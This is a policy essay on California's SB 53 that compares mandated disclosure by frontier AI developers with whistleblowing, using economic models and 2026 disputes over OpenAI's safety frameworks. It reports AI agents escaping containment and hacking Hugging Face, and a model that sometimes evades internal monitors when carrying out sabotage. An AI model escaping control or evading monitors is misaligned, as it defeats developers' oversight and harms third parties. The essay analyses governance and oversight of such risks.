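# Mandatory transparency for frontier AI companies and whistleblowing: substitutes or complements?

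## What the law makes AI companies disclose, and what it lets employees disclose

Several laws now require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the dangers of their systems and to notify officials of serious incidents. Some of the same laws protect employees who report wrongdoing or danger. Do the required disclosures reduce the need for whistleblowers, or are whistleblowers needed to expose disclosures that are false, incomplete or missing?

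Mandated disclosure is information that a company must by law publish or give to officials. Lawmakers tend to require it when a company knows more about a hazard than outsiders do. This is true of AI developers, who run most of the tests and hold the logs. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. The same failed safety test may become known because the company had to publish it or because an employee reported it.

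California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers disclosures by both AI companies and their employees. It became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the act has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

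SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom then convened a working group of AI experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out principles under the motto "trust but verify". According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group's near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, added the transparency duties to SB 53 in July 2025, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

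Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the resulting division of labour. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The enacted text, available in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also gives employees a role. In its opening findings, the Legislature lists whistleblower protections alongside public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency".

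### Which companies the act covers

The act applies to frontier models, which are foundation models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the act's requirements apply only to large frontier developers.

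Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers meet SB 53's definitions, and the law does not require developers to publish how much computing a model took. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. By July, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of developers governed by SB 53 and its counterparts in New York, Illinois and the European Union. The Legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who meets them.

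### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Two definitions fix the reach of nearly every duty in the act, and small differences of wording in them matter a good deal.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage or losses exceeding $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

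- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or, had a human done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense);
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. LawAI points out that if a human directs the model to carry out a cyberattack, the attack falls outside the second category, however large it is, and that deaths spread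 over separate events may not count as a "single incident".

A *critical safety incident* is any of four things:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or their unauthorized modification or exfiltration, if anyone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
2. harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has materialized;
3. a loss of control over a frontier model that leads to death or bodily injury;
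4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test meant to provoke such deception.

The first three categories apply only after someone has been harmed or, under the second, after a catastrophe has caused damage. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, and it requires both deception of the developer and a demonstrable rise in catastrophic risk. If a model breaks out of a test environment and hacks another company's computers but injures nobody, the event may therefore not count as a critical safety incident. In the act's first year, after OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety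 law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Newsom responded in September by asking officials, among other things, how to extend the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The recommendations, released on November 18, include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are proposals, so the four categories above remain the law.

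The part of the act that protects employees defines these terms slightly differently. Its definitions cover foundation models generally, and its first category of critical safety incident includes stolen or altered weights that lead only to "damage to, or loss of, property". A theft of weights that costs money but hurts nobody therefore counts as a critical safety incident for deciding which employees get special protection but not, under the first category, for deciding what the company must report.

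### Safety frameworks

Every large frontier developer must write a "frontier AI framework", here called a safety framework, that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must publish the framework on its website, implement it and comply with it. The major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, but the Legislature found the reporting uneven.

The act requires the framework to cover ten subjects. The company must describe the thresholds at which it would judge a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it would then apply, and how it reviews those mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe the role of outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and its internal governance. The framework must also address the risk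 that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, the company's use of national and international standards, and its rules for updating the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

The act lists the topics a framework must cover, and the company chooses its own thresholds and mitigations. It must then follow that framework, and failing to do so carries the same maximum penalty as failing to publish one. Because a developer can break the law by skipping a test it promised, but hardly by promising little, a cautious legal department has some reason to keep the promises vague.

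### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. For smaller developers, the report covers the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

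Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework. A company may include all this in a longer document, and many already publish one, usually called a "system card" or "model card".

Two features of the act limit how much the public learns. First, it requires only summaries, so companies can keep the underlying test data private. Second, the duty to publish a transparency report begins when a company deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. A company can therefore train a powerful model and have its own staff use it for months without having to publish a report.

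### Notification of critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the company discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so neither applies to an incident that the company's monitoring misses.

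The short reporting form calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. Developers may amend their reports as they learn more. Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, which OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. The act requires OES to review developers' reports but lets it decide whether to review those from the public.

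The act exempts these notifications from the California Public Records Act, so the public, including journalists, cannot obtain them with a records request. OES or the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, though CalMatters (2025) reported that these recipients may get versions with trade secrets removed. Starting in 2027, OES must give the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed.

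### Summaries of risk from internal use

The fourth disclosure partly fills the gap that the transparency report leaves. Large frontier developers must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing.

These summaries are the least visible of the four. The company submits them confidentially, the records exemption covers them, and OES must restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". The annual report on incidents doesn't draw on them either. If a company's summary describes its internal models as safer than its own researchers believe they are, the only outsiders who could question it are a few state officials, who have the summary but not the assessment.

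### False statements, redactions and penalties

Besides requiring disclosure, the law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

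Companies may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with revenue at the $500 million threshold, the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to notify OES of an incident, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no penalty for smaller ones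 that fail to do so.

It is less clear how the Attorney General would learn of a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, objected that the act contains no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but Moses notes that neither requires developers to be audited. ARI's point about verification still held in late November 2026.

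### What whistleblowing is

Suppose a safety engineer discovers that her company released a model without running a test it had promised in its published framework. She could respond in several ways, which the law treats very differently.

She can report internally, to her manager or to a colleague with the authority to investigate. Most employees would probably start here, since an internal report is the quickest way to get a mistake fixed and the least likely to end their careers. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel for these reports, a provision that Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts among the act's steps forward. But the people who receive the report may be the ones who skipped the test.

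An employee can also report to the Attorney General or another government body. An official can investigate and, if the law has been broken, go to court. In California, the employee does not have to report internally first.

In both cases her report is a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids her employer to retaliate against her for making it. California's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI summarizes, protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The engineer is protected even if she is wrong about the test, as long as her belief was reasonable. SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law.

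Protection from retaliation gives an employee a legal claim after the company fires her. If she can show that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can award damages or order the company to stop retaliating. The state can add a fine of up to $10,000, which LawAI considers too small to deter a company of this size. The protection covers only employees, and LawAI considers the exclusion of contractors a serious limit because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

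The engineer might instead send the evidence to a newspaper. A reporter can put it before the public within days, which no official is likely to do, but cannot compel the company to hand over a single document. The legal position also changes. LawAI finds no explicit protection in SB 53 for disclosure to the public, even in the face of imminent danger, so she would risk dismissal and perhaps a suit for breach of confidentiality. (Illinois may prove more generous: METR reads its new law as possibly protecting disclosures to the press.)

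Or she might resign and say why in public. If she respects her confidentiality agreement, she may be able to say little more than that she has lost trust in the company's leadership. Readers would learn that someone well placed is worried, but they may not learn about the test, and an investigator would still have to find it.

Like an incident notification, a protected report to the authorities therefore usually ends up in a government file. The records exemption also covers the reports that safety staff make under SB 53. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized summary of these reports each year.

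| | Company's mandated disclosure | Employee's protected report |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The developer, which chooses the wording | One employee, or a few, with whatever they have seen |
| Motive | Legal duty; for large developers, a penalty of up to $1 million per violation | The employee's own judgment that something is unlawful or dangerous |
| Recipient | The public, for safety frameworks and transparency reports; OES or another authority for incidents; OES for internal-use summaries | A manager or a colleague with authority to investigate; the Attorney General or another government body |
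| Timing | Set by events and deadlines: a model's release, 15 days or 24 hours after discovery of an incident, usually every three months for internal use | Whenever the employee decides, including before any harm |
| Publicity | Frameworks and transparency reports are public, with redactions; the rest is confidential | Usually confidential; anonymized annual summaries of safety staff's reports from 2027 |

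## What it would mean for disclosure rules to replace whistleblowing or to need it

Mandated disclosures and whistleblowers' reports have different authors and usually different readers, but both can reveal the same hazard, so each may affect how much the other is worth. Two measures are substitutes if strengthening one lowers the added value of the other, and complements if strengthening one raises it. Two smoke alarms in the same kitchen are substitutes because the second adds less protection than the first, while a smoke alarm and a fire extinguisher are complements because the alarm wakes someone who can use the extinguisher.

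Added value here means the increase in the chance that someone who can act on a hazard learns of it. The definitions concern how that value changes, not how large it is. Two measures can therefore be substitutes and still both be well worth having, especially when a single missed hazard could kill many people.

People often describe whistleblowers as a backstop for disclosure rules, meaning a check that is mainly useful for catching the rules' failures. A backstop is a substitute, though the word may suggest a complement, because it has less to catch as the rules improve. The exception is when the rules work partly because the backstop exists.

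Discussions of disclosure rules and whistleblowing often conflate three questions. The first is whether companies and insiders reveal the same facts. The second is whether the possibility of whistleblowing changes how truthfully companies disclose. The third is whether disclosure rules change how many insiders speak, since the rules might embolden employees or persuade them that they need not bother. The answers can point in different directions, so answering only one question isn't enough to determine whether the two measures are substitutes.

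### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose that an AI model has a dangerous capability unknown to outsiders. The company reports it with chance *r*, and an insider reveals it with chance *w*. If the two act independently, the hazard stays hidden only when both keep quiet. It therefore becomes known with chance

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

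Without whistleblowing, the chance would be *r*, so whistleblowing adds *w*(1 − *r*), the chance that an insider speaks multiplied by the chance that the company has not.

Before any mandate, let *r* and *w* both be 0.2. A low *r* is a fair starting point for technology companies. The law review article *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* says that they have near-complete control over information about themselves, and that lawmakers and the public have come to depend on leaks. With these values, the chance that the hazard becomes known is 0.36, and whistleblowing accounts for 0.16 of that.

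A mandate then raises *r* to 0.6. If nothing else changes, the hazard becomes known with probability 0.68, but whistleblowing now adds only 0.08. The mandate also adds less where insiders sometimes speak (0.32) than where they never do (0.40), so the two are substitutes.

The mandate may also change how many insiders speak up. An employee who was only uneasy about a test result may be readier to come forward once hiding it is illegal. If *w* rises to 0.4, whistleblowing again adds 0.16, as it did before the mandate. Because the mandate has halved the share of hazards that the company hides, *w* has to double for whistleblowing to keep its value, and more than double for the two to be complements. A mandate could also lower *w* if employees assume that the company's report has taken care of the matter. At *w* = 0.1, whistleblowing would add only 0.04.

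Changes in honesty can matter more. Suppose *w* stays at 0.2 and the company reports with chance 0.6, but would report with chance 0.3 if it did not fear exposure by an insider. Whistleblowing then raises the chance that the hazard becomes known from 0.3 to 0.68, adding 0.38, and the mandate and whistleblowing are complements. This assumes that fear of exposure did not affect *r* before the mandate, when silence was lawful. In this example, the two would still be complements with a smaller drop in honesty, as long as losing whistleblowing pushed *r* below 0.52.

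Only 0.08 of that 0.38 comes from hazards that an insider reveals and the company does not. The other 0.30 comes from the company's own reports, so counting tips would miss most of the value of whistleblowing.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Hazard becomes known, with whistleblowing | Without whistleblowing | Added value of whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate: *r* = 0.2, *w* = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
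| Mandate lifts *r* to 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Mandate lifts *r* to 0.6 and *w* to 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Mandate lifts *r* to 0.6, but only to 0.3 without fear of exposure | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Suppose that out of 100 hazards, the company reports 60 and insiders reveal 20. Whistleblowing adds nothing if all 20 are among the 60, but it adds 0.20, more than double the 0.08 in the table, if all 20 are among the 40 that the company hid. Insiders have some reason to focus on hidden hazards, since few people would risk a career to reveal what their employer has already published. But both the company and its staff will tend to miss a hazard that is hard to notice.

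### When a company would rather conceal

The largest effect in the example depends on companies being more honest when they fear exposure. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh costs and benefits even when the law requires disclosure and penalizes silence. On that assumption, a company conceals a hazard when

cost of disclosing > chance of exposure × loss from exposure.

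Suppose, again with invented figures, that disclosure would cost a company $20 million, perhaps by delaying a release, and that concealment has a 20 percent chance of being exposed. If exposed, the company would lose the same $20 million and also pay SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. The expected loss from concealment is 20 percent of $21 million, or $4.2 million, which is less than the cost of disclosure. The company would do better to conceal unless the chance of exposure rose above 95 percent.

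Now suppose exposure also brings lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation, for a total loss of $500 million. At the same 20 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss is $100 million, five times the cost of disclosure. The company reports the hazard, and would do so at any chance above 4 percent.

Losses on that scale are plausible for a large company. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8 percent, relative to the market, in the five days around public allegations by employees. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $2.8 billion. However, those allegations concerned financial misdeeds, not hidden dangers.

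Whistleblowers therefore have little effect on a company's honesty if exposure leads only to a small fine. But if exposure would cost the company $500 million, raising the chance of it from 4 to 20 percent would lead the company to report every hazard whose disclosure costs between $20 million and $100 million. A change of this kind moves *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 in the worked example.

A company loses less by notifying OES in confidence than it would if it had to publish, so it has less reason to hide an incident. But an employee's report to the Attorney General may also stay confidential, so a company that hides an incident may face the larger losses only if the state sues or the press finds out.

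Stronger deterrents can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if it emerges after the sale that he withheld an estimate of the asset's value. As the damages or the chance of being caught increase, the seller discloses less often. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has kept quiet. However, *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) describes an equilibrium in which greater liability encourages disclosure. Dye's result also seems less relevant to SB 53's fines, which compensate no buyer, than to shareholder suits.

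### When silence gives a company away

If buyers are suspicious enough, companies might disclose their hazards even without a mandate or a whistleblower. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a closed box that may hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it holds. He may be vague or say nothing, but he can't lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that it is empty, so his best policy is to state the true number.

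Economists call this result unraveling. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand out, then the seller with the next best has reason to do the same, and so on until only the worst is silent. By the same reasoning, if a developer published no results from a bioweapons test, everyone would assume the worst, so the developer would publish any result better than that.

The argument works only if someone can check the seller's statements, and Grossman assumes that anyone can do so after the sale at no cost. He notes that an independent party can weigh a diamond but can't easily verify a claim that a product will make the buyer happy. A developer's statement that its safeguards are adequate is closer to the claim about happiness.

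Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. He points out that the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can repeat some published tests on a released model, but they will find it much harder to establish that the company didn't run another test with a worse result. An employee who ran such a test can tell them. Companies that expect this have less reason to omit bad results, and outsiders have more reason to trust that a report is complete.

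Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favorable items, and the buyer, knowing this, assumes the unreported items are less favorable. SB 53 makes similar selection possible because it requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments, not the full assessments.

Grossman argued that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure is free and anyone can check it. A broad law may even do harm, he argued, because sellers who fear lawsuits will bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. He advised "extreme caution" in applying this argument where disclosure is costly. He also allowed that a mandate appears useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. Officials and customers are in much the same position with a new frontier model.

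### Companies that report themselves

An incident notification is a form of self-reporting, which is also common in environmental and safety regulation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add self-reporting to a model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. They find that it saves the resources the authorities would use to detect people who come forward, and that those people face less risk because their sanction is certain.

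An offender who cares only about expected cost will report if reporting costs less on average than staying silent. With a $1 million fine and a 20 percent chance of detection, silence costs $200,000 on average, so the offender would accept any smaller charge for reporting. At a 2 percent chance of detection, the charge would have to be below $20,000. With no chance of detection, the offender would not report if doing so cost anything.

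Self-reporting thus reduces how much detection the state has to do, but it still depends on a credible threat of detection. Inspectors or auditors could provide that threat without whistleblowers, but California has no systematic inspection of AI developers, so insiders provide much of it there. If the threat worked perfectly, companies would report everything and whistleblowers would have almost nothing to add. A legislature could easily misread that as proof that whistleblowers no longer needed the state's protection.

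### Side effects inside the company

*Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) models a mandated disclosure together with a potential whistleblower. In the model, the information reaches investors rather than safety officials. A manager chooses how much of the firm's cash to invest and how much to divert for his own benefit. The firm must publish an imperfect signal of how the investment is going. The manager also briefs an employee privately and can distort the briefing, though doing so lowers his own payoff. The employee can leak what she has heard, and the share price reflects both the published signal and any leak.

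When mandated disclosure is more precise, investors put less weight on the leak, so the two are substitutes to the extent that their information overlaps. But in a version of the model where the manager can also distort the published signal, stronger rewards for whistleblowing complement disclosure by making that signal more accurate. Investors with a better leak rely less on the published signal, so the manager gains less by inflating it. This effect doesn't depend on fear of punishment, which the model leaves out.

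But he gains more by misleading the employee. Banerjee and colleagues find that very large rewards can do more harm than good when a firm's value depends heavily on its staff knowing the truth.

Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng reach a related conclusion about how many insiders speak up, summarized in the McCombs School of Business article *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. In their model, a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to the authorities. If the reward for reporting is too large, the manager keeps the defect to himself, so the worker can neither fix nor report it.

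Both models are theoretical and concern financial rewards. The effect is probably weaker under SB 53, which does not pay employees for reporting. Still, an AI company that feared leaks could restrict its most worrying test results to a few people, which would lower *w* and make the hazards harder to fix.

### Where AI companies depart from the theory

Unraveling relies on buyers to punish silence, which they do because they expect a bad product to hurt them. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the company's customers. A business that uses a model to write software has little financial reason to pay less for it just because the model might help a stranger make a pathogen.

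Grossman offers warranties as another remedy when nobody can easily verify quality. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and a seller who won't promise full compensation reveals doubts about his product. Warranties are poorly suited to catastrophic risk because a company may be unable to pay for the damage, and no payment would make up for the deaths.

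The theory also assumes that the seller knows what he is selling. An AI developer may be unaware of a dangerous capability because its tests have not revealed it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms that must pay to find out how risky their products are. Customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or has none to hide, so their suspicion is too weak to force every firm to disclose, and unraveling stops.

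In this setting, a duty to disclose gives a company less reason to test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety test is equally likely to give a good or a bad result, and that publishing a good result raises profits by $10 million while publishing a bad one lowers them by $8 million. Under a perfectly enforced duty to disclose, the test is worth $1 million to the company on average, compared with not testing. If disclosure is voluntary, suppose that suspicion costs every silent company $2 million, whether or not it has tested. The test then offers an even chance of replacing that $2 million loss with a $10 million gain, and a company that gets a bad result can stay silent and be no worse off than if it hadn't tested. The test is therefore worth $6 million on average. A company would run a test that costs $3 million under the voluntary rule but not under the mandatory one.

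Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either a mandatory or a voluntary disclosure rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra information firms acquire under a voluntary rule outweighs the bad news they hide. Matthias Dahm, Paula González and Nicolás Porteiro find, in a model summarized by the Nottingham School of Economics, that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information.

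Regulators could avoid the problem if they knew which tests each company should run, but SB 53 lets each company choose its own.

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can determine, at least some of the time, whether a firm has information that it failed to disclose. Insiders can help the state do this. If a developer says that it never ran a certain test, an employee may be the only person able to contradict it. But if the developer really didn't run the test, there is no result to leak, and the fear of leaks may have been one of its reasons for not running it.

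In the worked example, suppose that people at the company discover only half of the hazards, and that the chances of 0.6 and 0.2 apply to that half. The overall chance that a hazard becomes known falls from 0.68 to 0.34, and whistleblowing's contribution falls from 0.08 to 0.04. Without better testing, the total could not rise above 0.5 even if the company were perfectly honest and its employees were fearless.

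Most of these models also treat the company as a single actor that either knows of a hazard or does not. In practice, a small testing team may know of a hazard that the executives who sign the company's reports do not. An employee who tells them through SB 53's anonymous internal channel reveals nothing to the public, but she enables the company to disclose the hazard. Internal whistleblowing can therefore raise *r* even when the company did not intend to hide anything.

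## The case that disclosure rules make whistleblowers less necessary

If an AI company had to publish every dangerous fact it knew, accurately and at once, and a capable official read it all, an employee would add little by speaking up. No real law comes close to this, but the case for substitution needs only that better rules leave insiders with less to reveal. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

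1. The dangerous facts fall within the categories that companies must report.
2. Companies report them truthfully.
3. The reports arrive in time.
4. Someone reads them and can act.

A hazard has to pass all four tests. If 80 percent of the hazards that reach each test pass it, an invented figure, the rules bring 41 percent of all hazards to someone who can act. To reach the 0.6 chance in the worked example above, about 88 percent would have to pass each test.

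Nobody appears to have defended the whole argument in print. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues come closest, describing how companies disclose information and governments verify it. But they value SB 53 as a source of evidence for later policy and don't argue that it makes whistleblowers less necessary. They also write that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

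The separate premises do have supporters. On categories, the policy analyst Dean Ball has said that SB 53 is arguably better for leaving the details to companies, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards. Gallagher reports and disputes this view in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On truthfulness, OpenAI, which has an interest in the matter, says that it shares its findings publicly and is confident that it complies with the law. On timing, the Legislature presumably thought its deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours were short enough to be useful. OpenAI also wrote in its June 2026 proposal for a federal law that "transparency creates accountability", which is true only if someone reads the reports and can act on them.

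### The February allegation against OpenAI

The best evidence that disclosure can substitute for whistleblowing is that outsiders have found apparent violations of SB 53 by reading what companies publish. In 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, twice accused OpenAI of such violations, apparently without help from an insider.

The earlier one concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, though OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. For such models, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated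 California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project and is therefore not a neutral source, adds that OpenAI said in the system card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29, the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

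OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. The model had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's proxy tests, and the company's internal experts agreed. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

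The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the framework came out, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This suggests that the critics did not invent their reading for this dispute, though it doesn't establish what OpenAI meant.

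### OpenAI's two frameworks

On May 28, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It also kept the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and the new one as applying the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

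| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
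| Levels | "High" and "Critical" | Tiers 1 to 3, with none yet for harmful manipulation |

A company may have good reasons for this arrangement. It can revise its own policy as the science changes and go further than the law requires without making each experiment a legal duty. But SB 53 penalizes a large developer for not following its designated framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in its own policy may no longer violate that requirement. The act's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply.

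Anthropic did this before OpenAI. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Gallagher writes, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that defined risk tiers but attached no binding mitigations to them. It kept its more detailed commitments in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The September allegation

In September the Midas Project compared the new framework with the reports for three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. The watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). On its reading, OpenAI had committed to assessing every new model in four risk categories and assigning it a tier in each. OpenAI had published no tiers for any of the three releases.

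OpenAI had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) it treated that family of models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the top level. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's escaped agents had illustrated in July when they attacked Hugging Face. (It does cover AI self-improvement, which OpenAI counts under loss of control in the newer framework.)

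OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer framework explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. It didn't explain why it had published no tiers.

The governance framework gives OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI commits to using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. But it also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control harms, and that the results of its assessments go into the transparency reports required by SB 53. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under this framework, the act required it to publish a summary of the results. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have departed from the framework.

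OpenAI's best answer is probably that it published the substance under other headings. The Astra card has long sections on alignment and on monitorability, which is how well monitoring can catch misbehavior. OpenAI reports there that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage. On the framework's loss-of-control scale, a Tier 2 model can evade detection "reliably". Without a published tier, readers can't tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra meets that description. They lose much less information from the missing cybersecurity tier, because OpenAI's descriptions of Critical and Tier 3 are very similar.

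OpenAI updated the Astra card on three dates in September but listed no tiers among the changes. The section titles in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still follow the Preparedness Framework's categories.

### The official response

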